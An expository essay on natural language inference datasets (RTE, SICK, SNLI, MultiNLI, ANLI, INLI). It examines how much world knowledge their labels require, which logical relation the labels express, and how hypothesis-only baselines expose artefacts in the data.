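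According to *Curing the SICK and Other NLI Maladies* (Kalouli, Hu and colleagues, 2022), Zaenen and her colleagues wanted the organisers to specify whether a pair required world knowledge, and of what type, and to mark the kind of inference involved. They also thought that some RTE pairs shouldn't count as inferences at all, because they depended on a vast amount of knowledge that not every speaker has.

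Such marks would help explain a system's errors. If a system fails to infer that Bill solved the problem, it is missing something about English, but it may fail to infer that the Algerians are in France just because it is missing a fact about Paris.

Christopher Manning, a Stanford computer scientist who later helped create SNLI, replied in 2006. He wanted a more natural task, in which untrained people label pairs as they would in real life, without definitions or detailed guidelines. In the abstract of his talk *Robust Textual Inference* (Manning, 2006), he described the task as drawing conclusions from a text "as a human would", using whatever common sense is necessary.

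His examples came from applications. A search for whether mobile phones affect male fertility should find an article reporting that they can reduce sperm count, even if the search and the article share almost no words. When a customer writes "My Squeezebox regularly skips during music playback", a support system should conclude that the customer has set up the device and can hear music through it. Neither conclusion strictly follows, since somebody else may have set it up and the customer may be passing on a complaint. But a support system that didn't draw these conclusions would have to ask many unnecessary questions.

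Another of Manning's examples shows why the kinds of inference are hard to separate. In the text, Jorma Ollila held several management positions at Nokia "before taking the helm in 1992", and the expected conclusion is that he has served as the company's CEO. Drawing it requires knowing that "taking the helm" means taking charge, which is a fact about English, and that the person in charge of a large company is usually its CEO, which is a fact about companies. But one could argue that anyone who knows what "CEO" means already knows the second fact.

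According to Poliak, Manning was among the critics of the word "entailment", and Zaenen and her co-authors preferred "textual inference". Both sides agreed that many RTE pairs weren't entailments in the linguist's sense, but disagreed about whether annotators should record which ones.

Crouch, Karttunen and Zaenen replied to Manning later in 2006 in "Circumscribing is not excluding". They argued that inferences can be sorted into kinds without discarding any of them. The pair about Algerians could stay in the test, with the answer True and a note that it requires knowledge of geography.

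This is a good reply if the purpose is to find out what a system understands, but Manning's applications need the right answer, and a note about its source doesn't change it. Notes are also expensive to collect. Ordinary people can label pairs by the hundred thousand, but few of them could tell a conventional implicature from an entailment.

The makers of the large datasets mostly took Manning's side in practice. According to Kalouli and colleagues, the field never reached a formal consensus but came to prefer natural judgements by untrained people. The workers who labelled SICK, for example, saw one short example of each relation and no detailed guidelines. The RTE organisers kept a loose standard too. In *Recognizing textual entailment*, Dagan, Dolan and colleagues (2009) still described the goal as finding what a reader can "plausibly" infer.

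### Logical and common-sense labels

Kalouli and colleagues returned to the dispute by trying to correct SICK. Its creators had limited the encyclopaedic knowledge that the sentences required, so it should have caused fewer problems than most datasets. But it contains pairs like this one:

- **Premise:** The woman is cutting a tomato.
- **Hypothesis:** The woman is slicing a tomato.

A logician would label this pair neutral, because the woman may be cutting the tomato into squares. Most other people would probably choose entailment, since slicing is a common way to cut a tomato, though some would choose neutral. Annotators who fully understand both sentences can still disagree, because the instructions don't specify which standard to use.

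At first Kalouli and colleagues kept the usual single label. They ran four rule-based inference programs over the corpus to label as many pairs as possible, and then tried to label the rest by hand using detailed guidelines. This didn't work, and they concluded that no guidelines could be specific enough to remove the disagreements.

They propose annotating logical and common-sense judgements separately, on a scale that runs from nonsensical inferences to strictly logical ones, with common sense in between. Inferences at either end have a single definite answer. "The man is shouting" can never entail "The man is quiet" if both sentences are about the same man at the same moment. Common-sense inferences can have a mixture of labels because people's common sense varies. The tomato pair would be neutral by logic, but would get mostly entailment labels and some neutral ones by common sense. In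 a small trial on 100 MultiNLI pairs, people without expert training could use the scheme.

Having both answers makes a system's errors easier to interpret. A system that answers "neutral" for the tomato pair may have understood the sentences but applied the stricter standard, and its developers can see this if it does so consistently. But the scheme doesn't identify which piece of knowledge a common-sense inference needs, so it supplies only part of what Zaenen and her co-authors wanted. It also requires annotators to agree on what words strictly mean, and Cooper and colleagues' example of a car with runners instead of wheels suggests that they sometimes won't.

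### How many entailments are implied?

SNLI and MultiNLI have no labels for the kind of inference each pair requires. In *Entailed Between the Lines*, Havaldar, Alvari and colleagues (2025) trained a model to estimate this for the entailed pairs. They call an entailment *explicit* if it follows from the words and grammar of the premise, including synonyms, paraphrases and what the pronouns refer to. An *implied* entailment also requires something more, such as logical reasoning, world knowledge, an understanding of conversation or the interpretation of figurative language.

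In one example, a supermarket cashier asks Alex whether he has brought a bag. Alex curses himself for forgetting and tells the cashier that he needs to buy one. The text explicitly entails that Alex needs to buy a bag, but only implies that the shop doesn't give bags away.

Their dataset, Implied NLI (INLI), has 10,000 premises with four hypotheses each. They had Google's Gemini-Pro model write the pairs using material from existing collections about indirect answers and social norms. They then trained T5-XXL, an older Google language model, to tell INLI's implied entailments from its explicit ones, which it did with 97.3% accuracy. They ran this classifier on the entailed pairs in the test sets of SNLI, MultiNLI and two newer datasets: Adversarial NLI (ANLI), whose writers tried to fool existing models, and WANLI, which human workers and a language model produced together.

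In a separate experiment, Havaldar and colleagues trained a T5-XXL model on each of the four datasets and tested whether it recognised the entailments in INLI:

| Dataset | Share of its entailments classed as implied | Accuracy on INLI's implied entailments after training on the dataset | Accuracy on INLI's explicit entailments |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 9.33% | 50.0% | 94.3% |
| MultiNLI | 3.68% | 52.8% | 96.5% |
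| ANLI | 15.66% | 71.4% | 98.3% |
| WANLI | 5.48% | 52.5% | 90.5% |

By this count, the great majority of entailed hypotheses in all four datasets follow from the wording of the premise. Models trained on SNLI, MultiNLI or WANLI recognised over 90% of the explicit entailments but only about half of the implied ones. The model trained on ANLI, which has the largest share of implied entailments, did much better.

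Every pair in this part of the test is an entailment, so a model that always answered "entailment" would have scored 100%. It is therefore misleading to compare the scores near 50% to random guessing, as Havaldar and colleagues do. A model that scored 50% answered "neutral" or "contradiction" for half of the pairs, and "neutral" is sometimes a reasonable answer. In one INLI premise, Teresa asks her colleague Alicia whether she wants to hang out later, and Alicia replies, "I could do with a stiff drink." The hypothesis is that Alicia hopes to spend time with Teresa later. She probably does, but she might want to drink alone, and under the MultiNLI instructions an entailed hypothesis had to be "definitely correct".

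A follow-up experiment fits this explanation. Havaldar and colleagues further trained a model on INLI after it had been trained on the older datasets, merging the two kinds of entailment into one label. Its accuracy rose from 77.8% to 90.9% on INLI, fell by only 1.3 points on SNLI, and barely changed on MultiNLI. The model may have learned more about conversation and social norms from INLI. But it had already been trained on a huge amount of text, so it may mainly have learned that likely conclusions are labeled as entailments in INLI.

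The shares in the table are also much less exact than their two decimal places suggest. Two of the researchers checked 80 of the classifier's decisions and agreed with 92% of them on average. Half of these decisions were "implied" and half were "explicit", but in MultiNLI the classifier had called more than 96% of the entailments explicit. Even a small error rate among so many pairs would hide a lot of implied entailments. If 8% of the decisions of each type were wrong, the true share in MultiNLI would be:

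0.92 × 3.68% + 0.08 × 96.32% ≈ 11%

The same calculation gives about 16% for SNLI. These corrected figures are rough, since the sample was small and the errors may not have been evenly spread. But they show that the real share in MultiNLI could easily be three times the reported one.

"Implied" also doesn't mean "requires world knowledge". Understanding Alicia's reply mostly requires knowing how people answer invitations. The inference from "dogs" to "animals" would presumably count as explicit because it follows from the meaning of "dog", although it is also a fact about the world that dogs are animals.

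Finally, Havaldar and colleagues classified only entailed pairs, which make up about a third of SNLI. The other labels can require knowledge too. A reader has to know that the Atlantic and the Pacific are different oceans to see that a boat can't have sunk in both.

### Outside knowledge in ANLI

An earlier study, *ANLIzing the Adversarial Natural Language Inference Dataset* by Williams, Thrush and Kiela, covered all three labels and relied on a linguist, who spent several hundred hours tagging the 3,200 pairs in ANLI's development sets. The tagging scheme had 40 types of inference, and a pair could have several tags. The linguist used a tag only if a person would need that type of inference to reach the correct label, so a pair that merely contained a number didn't get a tag for numbers.

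The most common broad category was "Reasoning", which covers common facts, judgements of plausibility, and knowledge of which things contain others, such as Germany being in Europe. It applied to 58.4% of the pairs from ANLI's first round of data collection, 62.7% from the second and 63.9% from the third. The narrower "Facts" tag is closer to what people usually mean by background knowledge. It covers facts that an average person would know but a model might lack, such as Australia being the land of koalas and kangaroos. About 19% of the pairs in the first round needed such a fact, and about 25% in the later rounds.

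Around half of the pairs tagged "Reasoning" were neutral, so a count of entailments would have missed them. One premise describes Kota Ramakrishna Karanth, an Indian politician whose brother was a well-known novelist. The hypothesis is that he had a brother who was a novelist and a politician. The model the writer was trying to fool predicted "entailment". The correct label is neutral, because the premise doesn't mention whether the brother was also a politician.

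These figures are hard to reconcile with the 15.66% that Havaldar and colleagues report for ANLI. If a third of the pairs are entailments, the tags imply that between 46% and 57% of the entailed pairs need some form of reasoning, depending on the round. The two teams used different parts of ANLI and different categories, so the figures needn't match, but a threefold gap suggests that the answer depends heavily on how researchers distinguish understanding the words from reasoning beyond them.

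Trained linguists don't always draw this line in the same place. When a second expert tagged 300 of the pairs, the two agreed on the broad categories 72% of the time on average; the researchers put chance agreement at 50%. The second expert took about 35 hours, or seven minutes per pair. At that speed, tagging all of SNLI would take more than 66,000 hours. What Zaenen and her colleagues asked for would have been useful, but very hard to provide for a dataset of that size.

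Williams and colleagues also measured the average probability that each of eight language models gave to the correct label for each type of inference. The best model, ALBERT-XXLarge, averaged 0.61 on pairs that needed reasoning and 0.64 on pairs that needed numbers. Its lowest average was 0.56, on a category called "Tricky", which includes wordplay, changes in word order and implicatures. Pairs that depended on facts remained difficult even though they were common in the data. A lack of outside knowledge was therefore a weakness of these models, but their trouble with the language itself was at least as serious.

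ANLI can't show how often ordinary text requires such knowledge, because its writers succeeded by finding whatever the models of 2019 were bad at. Those weaknesses changed from round to round. For instance, questions about numbers became rarer once the models had trained on earlier examples of them.

Some of the knowledge that ANLI requires is also out of date. One premise is about *Toolbox Murders*, a 2004 remake of a 1978 film with the same name. The hypothesis is "Toolbox Murders is both 41 years old and 15 years old." The gold label is entailment because those ages were correct in 2019, when the hypothesis was written. A system that calculates the films' ages as of 2026 would get 48 and 22, answer "contradiction", and be marked wrong.

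### The one-word test of 2018

In *Breaking NLI Systems with Sentences that Require Simple Lexical Inferences*, Glockner, Shwartz and Goldberg (2018) tested systems trained on SNLI on a much more basic kind of knowledge, namely how common words relate to one another. They took premises from SNLI's training set and replaced one word or short phrase in each to make a hypothesis. For example, "The man is holding a saxophone" became "The man is holding an electric guitar", which contradicts the premise because SNLI assumes that both sentences describe the same scene.

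All the replacement words occurred in SNLI's training data, so a system couldn't fail just because a word was new to it. Three workers checked each pair, and 8,193 pairs remained. The researchers estimated human accuracy at 94.1%, compared with 87.7% on SNLI's own test set, so the new pairs were easier for people. The systems found them much harder:

| System, trained on SNLI | SNLI test set | One-word test |
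|---|---|---|
| Decomposable Attention | 84.7% | 51.9% |
| Residual-Stacked-Encoder | 86.0% | 62.2% |
| ESIM | 87.9% | 65.6% |
| KIM (ESIM with WordNet added) | 88.6% | 83.5% |

WordNet is a hand-built database of relations between words, such as which words are opposites and which name kinds of the same thing. Glockner and colleagues also wrote a simple program that looked up the original word and its replacement in WordNet and ignored the rest of the sentence. The program scored 85.8%, higher than any of the neural systems.

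These scores do not measure overall ability at inference, because 7,164 of the 8,193 pairs are contradictions. A program that always answered "contradiction" would score 87.4% and beat everything in the comparison, including the WordNet program. Glockner and colleagues acknowledged the imbalance and advised using the test only as a supplement to SNLI. Still, the test shows that the systems often missed contradictions created by changing a single word.

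The systems could learn that two words were incompatible, but they often needed to see that particular pair in a contradiction during training. When no contradiction in SNLI's training data had the original word in the premise and its replacement in the hypothesis, ESIM got 40.2% of the pairs right. With one to four such examples its accuracy was 70.6%, and with a hundred or more it was 98.5%. ESIM was 96.1% accurate on colours, which often appear in photo captions, and 3.3% accurate on planets, which seldom do. Adding MultiNLI to the training data raised its overall score on the test to 74.9%.

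The argument from common sense requires a system to have the relevant fact available and to apply it, and a system can fail to apply a fact it has. KIM had access to WordNet but got only 5% of the planet pairs right, while the simple WordNet program got them all right. There were just 60 of these pairs, so this is a small piece of evidence.

This test is now outdated as a measure of systems. The systems of 2018 started with little more than a list of numbers representing each word and learned everything else from the training pairs. Today's language models are trained on far more text and can tell Mars from Venus. But the experiment also revealed a weakness in SNLI that newer models don't fix. Adding WordNet to ESIM raised its score on the one-word test by 18 points, while the reported gain on SNLI was only 0.6 points. A team that looked only at SNLI would have concluded that knowledge of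 how words relate was hardly worth adding.

### How much can a system lack and still score well?

A similar estimate is possible for implied entailments. About 34% of SNLI's test pairs are entailments. If 9.33% of those are implied, they make up 3.2% of the test, and a system that missed half of them would lose 1.6 points. The model that Havaldar and colleagues trained on MultiNLI missed 47% of INLI's implied entailments. If a system missed the same proportion in MultiNLI, where a reported 3.68% of entailments are implied, it would lose about 0.6 points. With the corrected shares of 16% for SNLI and 11% for MultiNLI, the losses would be 2.7 and 1.7 points. A system could therefore miss about half of the implied entailments in either dataset and still score above 97% if it got everything else right.

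This is a serious problem for the argument from common sense, whose second step was that pairs from unrestricted text require an enormous range of knowledge. MultiNLI's premises come from many kinds of text, but workers wrote the hypotheses for the dataset, and the easiest way to write something "definitely correct" about a sentence is to paraphrase part of it. The resulting entailment can be valid but require very little knowledge of the world. The Beatles pair, which required much more, came from the first RTE challenge, where annotators looked for pairs that resembled the problems of real applications.

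ANLI is better evidence for the argument because about a fifth to a quarter of its pairs need an outside fact. But a model could still get a high overall score mainly from the pairs that don't. Accuracy on the pairs tagged "Facts" would be more informative, if someone first corrected the labels that depend on the year being 2019.

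## What logical relation do the labels stand for?

An accuracy score is hard to interpret without knowing what the labels mean, because the same answer can be right under one definition and wrong under another. Gubelmann, Niklaus and Handschuh use the premise "The streets are wet" and the hypothesis "It has rained" in *A Philosophically-Informed Contribution to the Generalization Problem of Neural Natural Language Inference*. If "entailment" means that the premise gives good reason to believe the hypothesis, this pair is an entailment. If it means that the hypothesis can't be false when the premise is true, the pair is neutral, because a street-cleaning crew could have wet the streets.

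Tests of consistency also depend on how the labels are defined. Suppose a system labels a pair "contradiction" but answers "neutral" when the two sentences are swapped. Most people would say that if one sentence contradicts another, the reverse is also true, which would make these answers inconsistent. In *Reverse-engineering NLI*, Blanck, Noble and Chatzikyriakidis (2026) point out that whether this is an error depends on the definition of contradiction, which many NLI papers never give. They compare three definitions of the labels and then use a trained model's answers to estimate which one the model learned from SNLI.

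### Why the material conditional fails

The simplest definition uses the "if" of introductory logic courses, which logicians call the material conditional. "If P, then H", written P → H, is true whenever P is false or H is true. With P as the premise, H as the hypothesis and ¬ for "not", entailment would be P → H and contradiction would be P → ¬H. A neutral pair would be one for which neither holds. Blanck and colleagues found two earlier papers that define the labels in this way, and showed that it can't work:

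1. P → H is false only if P is true and H is false.
2. P → ¬H is false only if P is true and H is true.
3. A neutral pair would need both conditionals to be false, so H would have to be both true and false.
4. No pair can therefore be neutral.

The definition also makes the label depend on the facts. If two dogs are running through a field, the hypothesis that some puppies are running to catch a stick would be an entailment when there are such puppies and a contradiction when there aren't. If no dogs are running, the premise is false and the hypothesis would be both. But SNLI's workers never saw the photos, so they couldn't have labelled pairs on this basis.

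The material conditional is also a poor model of the ordinary word "if." *Conditional and Modal Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Holliday, Mandelkern and Zhang, 2024) gives the example "No student will fail if she studies hard." On the material reading, this would imply that every student will study hard, because a material conditional is false only if its first part is true.

### Possible situations

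Whether a hypothesis follows from a premise seems to depend on what could be true as well as on what is true. Logicians write □ (box) for "in every possible situation" and ◇ (diamond) for "in at least one possible situation". Holliday and colleagues compare these symbols to "must" and "might". "It must be raining" means it is raining in every situation the speaker considers possible, and "It might be raining" means it is raining in at least one of them.

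Putting a box in front of the material conditional produces the strict conditional, □(P → H). By this definition, a premise entails a hypothesis if no possible situation makes the premise true and the hypothesis false. Blanck and colleagues also consider a version that requires the premise to be possible:

| Reading | Entailment | Contradiction | Neutral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Material conditional | P → H | P → ¬H | no pairs |
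| Strict conditional | □(P → H) | □(P → ¬H) | ◇(P and H), and also ◇(P and ¬H) |
| Strict conditional with a possible premise | ◇P, and also □(P → H) | ◇P, and also □(P → ¬H) | all other pairs |

The hypothesis about puppies is now correctly neutral, because in some possible situations where two dogs are running through a field, puppies are chasing a stick, and in others there are only the two dogs.

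Blanck and colleagues don't specify which situations count as possible. They suggest including only those that are similar enough to the real world, since annotators may use their knowledge of the world. The debate over background knowledge therefore becomes a debate over which situations to include. For example, "There are Algerians in Paris" entails "There are Algerians in France" only if we leave out situations in which Paris belongs to another country.

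The strict conditional has the odd consequence that an impossible premise entails every hypothesis. For example, "The bottle is completely full and completely empty" would entail "A dog is barking."

1. The premise is false in every possible situation.
2. A material conditional with a false first part is true, so P → H is true in every possible situation. The premise therefore entails that a dog is barking.
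3. For the same reason, P → ¬H is true in every possible situation, so the premise also contradicts the claim that a dog is barking.
4. Nothing in these steps depends on the dog. An impossible premise entails and contradicts every hypothesis.

This overlap arises only when the premise is impossible. If a premise that both entailed and contradicted H were true in some situation, H would be both true and false there. Requiring ◇P therefore removes the overlap. The pair about the bottle becomes neutral, pairs with possible premises keep their labels, and every pair has exactly one label.

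The extra requirement suits SNLI, whose premises describe photographs. If a caption is accurate, the situation it describes has occurred and is therefore possible. MacCartney and Manning had made a similar assumption about inference in general in *An extended model of natural logic* (2009), arguing that self-contradictory sentences are common in logic textbooks but rare in everyday speech.

### Which reading fits a trained model?

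Blanck and colleagues tested the readings by deriving new pairs from old ones. They could reverse a caption and its hypothesis, or pair two hypotheses of the same caption, since most SNLI captions have three. They also needed longer chains, in which a second hypothesis follows from the first. Three language models wrote the second hypotheses, using SNLI hypotheses as captions and following instructions close to those SNLI's workers had received.

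The researchers then trained a classifier based on the language model RoBERTa on SNLI, with 75,000 of its training pairs replaced by pairs from a version of DeepSeek-R1. They asked it to label the derived pairs, and counted only cases in which it had labelled the original pairs correctly. In the table, K is a sentence that DeepSeek-R1 wrote:

| Labels of the original pairs | Derived pair | Strict conditional predicts | Model agrees | Possible-premise reading predicts | Model agrees |
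|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P entails H, H entails K | P, then K | entailment | 96.8% | entailment | 96.8% |
| P entails H, H contradicts K | P, then K | contradiction | 98.3% | contradiction | 98.3% |
| P contradicts H | H, then P | contradiction | 79.5% | not entailment | 99.6% |
| P entails H, H contradicts K | K, then P | contradiction | 74.3% | not entailment | 99.9% |

Blanck and colleagues conclude that the possible-premise reading fits the model's answers better, but say they can't yet fully separate it from the strict conditional. The last two rows are weaker evidence for this conclusion than they appear. The possible-premise reading couldn't have scored lower than the strict conditional in these rows, whatever the model answered, because "not entailment" allows both "contradiction" and "neutral".

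The two readings also give different labels only when the premise is impossible. In a reversed pair, the premise is a sentence that a worker wrote as a hypothesis. The possible-premise reading would make a reversed contradiction neutral only if that sentence were impossible in itself, like the one about the bottle. But workers who need a false caption usually write something like "The pets are sitting on a couch", which is false of the photo but possible. The reversed pair is then a contradiction under both readings, so neither explains why the model labelled 20.1% of the reversed contradictions neutral.

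Blanck and colleagues found a more ordinary explanation when they read 50 of these neutral pairs. In 25 of them, the reversed pair mentioned "the man" (or something similar) before "a man". For instance, all five annotators chose contradiction for the SNLI premise "A man inspects the uniform of a figure in some East Asian country" and the hypothesis "The man is sleeping." When the pair is reversed, "a man" sounds like somebody new, and one man can sleep while another inspects a uniform. Only 8 of 50 reversed pairs that the model still labelled "contradiction" had this feature.

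The share of reversed contradictions that kept their label also depended on the training data, rising from 79.5% with pairs written by DeepSeek-R1 to 87.3% with pairs written by Llama 3.3. So the experiment gives good evidence that the model's answers mostly follow rules the two readings share, but little evidence for choosing between them. Testing the model on impossible premises would be more direct.

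### Are the sentences about the same situation?

The two men illustrate the coreference problem, which is that a label can depend on whether the premise and hypothesis refer to the same people, things and events. Bowman and colleagues designed SNLI around this problem. Their example was a pair of reports, one of a boat sinking in the Pacific and the other of a boat sinking in the Atlantic.

By the strict definition, the pair is neutral if there may be two boats, because the hypothesis could then be true or false when the premise is true. If we assume that there is only one boat, the hypothesis in effect becomes "That boat sank in the Atlantic Ocean." This and the premise can't both be true, so the label changes to contradiction, even though the definitions of the labels stay the same.

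The assumption can create entailments as well as contradictions:

| Premise | Hypothesis | If they describe the same things | If they may not |
|---|---|---|---|
| A boat sank in the Pacific Ocean. | A boat sank in the Atlantic Ocean. | contradiction | neutral |
| A fearful little boy is on a climbing wall. | A fearful little boy is on the ground. | contradiction | neutral |
| A tourist visited New York. | A tourist visited the city. | entailment | neutral |

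The pair about the boy comes from SICK, whose annotators received no guidance on whether the sentences described the same things. Kalouli, Real and de Paiva, in *Correcting Contradictions*, found 611 pairs, about 6% of the corpus, that annotators labelled a contradiction in one direction but not in the other. In 603 of these, the other label was neutral. Some sentences were ungrammatical or nonsensical, but the researchers attributed many mismatches to words like "a" and "some", which usually introduce something new.

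Kalouli and colleagues considered treating the boys as different boys, but this would have made nearly all the mismatched pairs neutral. They instead assumed that two sentences were about the same things if each described a single action or state and their meanings were close enough. They admitted that "close enough" is hard to define and might vary between annotators.

SNLI's photographs reduce the problem but don't remove it. Given the caption "A dog is lying in the grass", a worker can assume that the photo has one prominent dog and write a contradiction about that dog. But a photo of a busy street could easily contain both a sleeping man and a man inspecting a uniform, and Bowman and colleagues acknowledged that coreference was "not completely solved".

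MultiNLI has no photographs, and Williams and colleagues expected more trouble with abstract material such as government documents. To their surprise, annotators agreed about as often as on SNLI. They took this as a sign that everyone was using the same definition of the task, which is plausible because the instructions refer to "the situation or event" in the premise. But a system given only the pairs and labels has to learn from examples that both sentences are assumed to describe the same event. One that treats the two boats as different boats would lose points despite understanding both sentences.

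### Do SNLI and MultiNLI aim at deductive validity?

An inference is deductively valid if the premise cannot be true while the conclusion is false, a relation the strict conditional expresses. According to Blanck and colleagues, Gubelmann and three co-authors concluded in 2024 that SNLI and MultiNLI are best understood as aiming at deductive validity. The main evidence is the wording of the instructions. SNLI's workers had to write a caption that was "definitely" true, and Williams and colleagues describe a MultiNLI entailment as "necessarily true or appropriate whenever the premise is true". Both phrases exclude inferences that are only probable, such as the one from wet streets to rain.

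The instructions are good evidence of what the datasets' makers wanted, but workers didn't always provide it. Gubelmann and colleagues argued in 2022 that MultiNLI in practice consists of defeasible inferences, in which the premise supports the hypothesis without guaranteeing it. In one premise, the speaker asks a friend whether he hasn't said all along that he has no proofs. The hypothesis is "I've always had the proof that he did it", and the intended label is contradiction. But both sentences could be true if the speaker had been lying to his friend.

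They also objected that some premises are questions, such as "how about any matching programs". A question is neither true nor false, so it can't be the premise of a valid inference. The words "or appropriate" in the MultiNLI definition may be meant to cover such cases, but it is unclear what it means for a hypothesis to be appropriate to a question.

One could defend the deductive view by excluding situations in which people lie about their proofs. But the more situations we exclude because they are unlikely, the less deductive validity differs from the RTE standard of "most likely true". Blanck and colleagues note that the 2024 study doesn't specify which notion of deductive validity it uses, which makes it hard to say how many labels are mistakes.

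### What "neutral" leaves out

"Entailment" and "contradiction" each state a definite relation, while "neutral" only rules those two out. MacCartney and Manning distinguished seven relations, which they defined for words and phrases as well as whole sentences. Their list shows how much the three labels merge:

| Relation | Example | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Equivalence | couch, sofa | entailment |
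| Forward entailment | crow, bird | entailment |
| Negation (exactly one applies) | human, nonhuman | contradiction |
| Alternation (at most one applies) | cat, dog | contradiction |
| Reverse entailment | European, French | neutral |
| Cover (at least one applies) | animal, nonhuman | neutral |
| Independence | hungry, hippo | neutral |

If the premise is "There are animals outdoors" and the hypothesis is "Two dogs are running through a field", the label is neutral, although the hypothesis entails the premise. The label is also neutral if the hypothesis is about the price of tea. A system that can't tell these two kinds of pair apart scores no lower on the benchmark, even though anyone who understands the sentences can see the difference.

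Nighojkar, Laverghetta and Licato (2023), in *No Strong Feelings One Way or Another*, object instead that an annotator might choose "neutral" either because there is no strong reason for either of the other labels ("true neutral") or because there are strong reasons for both ("conflicting neutral"). Their example of a conflicting neutral is an SNLI pair about two people embracing, where the label depends on whether they are facing each other or one is hugging the other from behind. The pair has no gold label in SNLI because the annotators disagreed.

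In terms of the strict conditional, a true neutral is a pair whose hypothesis can be either true or false when the premise is true. A conflicting neutral doesn't stand for a single relation, because the label depends on how the sentences are interpreted.

The evidence that the distinction improves NLI models is limited. Nighojkar and colleagues knew of no dataset that recorded why annotators chose "neutral", so they had to infer the reason from how the votes were divided. They trained five models to use four labels instead of three, and the models did better when the fourth label came from splitting "neutral" by level of agreement than when it covered all pairs with low agreement. But splitting "entailment" or "contradiction" also worked better than the general disagreement label, so the results don't show that "neutral" has a problem the other labels lack.

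### Does a model agree with itself?

Even if a dataset's labels are doubtful, researchers can check whether a model's answers are consistent with each other. Srikanth and Rudinger (2025), in *NLI under the Microscope*, did this by breaking hypotheses into *atoms*, statements of one piece of information each. In one SNLI pair, the premise describes a father and daughter riding a lawn mower down a street, and the hypothesis is "two men cut grass by hand". The premise entails one atom of this hypothesis, "There are two people", and contradicts another, "There are two people who are men".

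They required a model's answers to follow three rules:

- If the premise entails the hypothesis, it must entail every atom.
- If the premise contradicts the hypothesis, it must contradict at least one atom.
- If the pair is neutral, at least one atom must be neutral and none may be a contradiction.

A small Llama model generated 3,263 atoms for 1,000 SNLI test pairs. Six language models, all from 2024 or earlier, labelled the full pairs after seeing 12 worked examples. Each model also judged whether the hypothesis entailed each atom, and for each model the researchers used only the atoms it had judged to be entailed.

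| Model | Accuracy on full pairs | Consistent answers | Consistent when the full label was right | Consistent when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 89.8% | 84.0% | 86.8% | 59.8% |
| GPT-4o | 88.5% | 87.9% | 89.6% | 74.8% |
| Llama 3 70B | 87.7% | 84.2% | 89.5% | 46.3% |
| Llama 3 8B | 85.2% | 81.2% | 88.2% | 41.2% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 84.2% | 80.9% | 85.9% | 54.4% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 82.1% | 74.4% | 80.4% | 46.9% |

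GPT-4o mini had the highest accuracy, but GPT-4o was more consistent. Multiplying accuracy by consistency on correctly labelled pairs gives the share of pairs on which a model was both right and consistent, which is about 78% for GPT-4o mini and 79% for GPT-4o.

Some of the inconsistencies aren't errors. The rule for contradictions doesn't hold in general, because a premise can contradict a combination of claims without contradicting any one of them. "Only one of the two men is wearing a hat" contradicts "The man on the left and the man on the right are wearing hats", but is neutral towards each half. Splitting a hypothesis can also remove the clues that it refers to the same people as the premise, so an atom may correctly get a different label.

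The rule for entailments is much safer because it holds under both the strict and the possible-premise readings. If a premise entails a hypothesis and the hypothesis entails an atom, the premise must entail the atom. Yet GPT-4o mini was consistent with it on only 78.8% of the pairs it labelled as entailments, and GPT-4o on 88.9%.

Srikanth and Rudinger also calculated the label of each full pair from a model's answers about the atoms. This gave accuracies between 74.9% and 84.8%, and every model did better when it labelled the whole hypothesis directly. That would be strange if the models reached their answers by checking each part of the hypothesis against the premise. The models may have had trouble with stilted atoms like "The thing the person is eating is a sandwich", which are rare in SNLI. They may also have labelled some hypotheses correctly without working out how the parts relate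 to the premise.

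## Can the label be guessed without the premise?

Hiding the premises is one way to test whether a benchmark requires inference. An NLI label describes a relation between two texts, so the hypothesis alone shouldn't determine it. Tsuchiya (2018), in *Performance Impact Caused by Hidden Bias of Training Data*, gives the example "Two children are swimming in the pool." This hypothesis follows from a premise about two boys swimming in the pool, contradicts one about two women swimming there, and is neutral given one about two girls playing basketball. Someone who saw only the hypothesis would have to guess, and if the three labels were equally common, would be right about a third of the time.

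A hypothesis-only baseline is a classifier trained and tested without the premises. In 2018 three research groups independently built such classifiers, which did much better than guessing. Gururangan and colleagues used fastText, an off-the-shelf program that represents a text by the words and pairs of neighbouring words it contains. It scored 67.0% on SNLI, compared with a majority-class baseline of 34.3%. On MultiNLI, where the baseline is about 35%, it scored 53.9% on the matched test set and 52.3% on the mismatched one. Tsuchiya used an even simpler classifier, Naive Bayes, which multiplies together one probability for each word in the hypothesis. It scored 63.3% on SNLI.

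Gururangan and colleagues conclude that artefacts are enough to classify two-thirds of SNLI correctly. This slightly overstates the problem because some of the correct answers are lucky guesses. A program that identified half the labels reliably and guessed the rest at random would score 0.50 + 0.50 × 1/3, or about 67%. By the same calculation, a score of 53.9% on MultiNLI corresponds to identifying about 31% of the labels reliably.

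A hypothesis-only score is only a minimum estimate of how much the hypotheses reveal about the labels, since a better classifier might find clues that a simpler one missed. A version of BERT trained on SNLI's hypotheses reached 72%. Newer classifiers don't always score higher, though. Román Jaimes (2025), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling*, got only 61.6% on SNLI with ELECTRA-Small, a compact language model, which is less than fastText had managed seven years earlier.

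### Which datasets have the problem?

Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018), in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, trained a neural hypothesis-only classifier on each of ten datasets. It beat the majority-class baseline on six of them:

| Dataset | Where the hypotheses came from | Most common label | Hypothesis only |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | people, writing for a requested label | 34.3% | 69.0% |
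| MultiNLI (matched development set) | people, writing for a requested label | 35.5% | 55.5% |
| SPR | templates about the participants in an event | 65.4% | 86.6% |
| SciTail | answers to school science questions | 60.0% | 66.6% |
| JOCI | programs that generate likely consequences | 57.3% | 62.6% |
| FN+ | premises with one word replaced | 57.5% | 61.1% |
| SICK | captions altered by rule | 56.9% | 56.9% |
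| MPE | simplified captions | 42.4% | 42.4% |
| ADD-1 | premises with an adjective added or removed | 85.3% | 85.3% |
| DPR | premises with a pronoun replaced | 50.0% | 50.0% |

SNLI had the largest gain, almost 35 points. MultiNLI, which used the same method with more varied premises, had a gain of 20 points. SPR had an equally large gain, though nobody wrote its hypotheses by hand. Poliak and colleagues found no general rule connecting how a dataset was made with how easy its labels were to guess.

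SPR and FN+ also show that a hypothesis can give away its label for different reasons. SPR covers properties such as whether a participant in an event was sentient. The classifier correctly accepted "Experts were sentient" and rejected "The campaign was sentient", which requires knowing something about experts and campaigns. Poliak and colleagues point out that using such knowledge is legitimate but doesn't test inference from a premise. It also violates the University of Washington slides' restriction that background knowledge alone must not yield the hypothesis.

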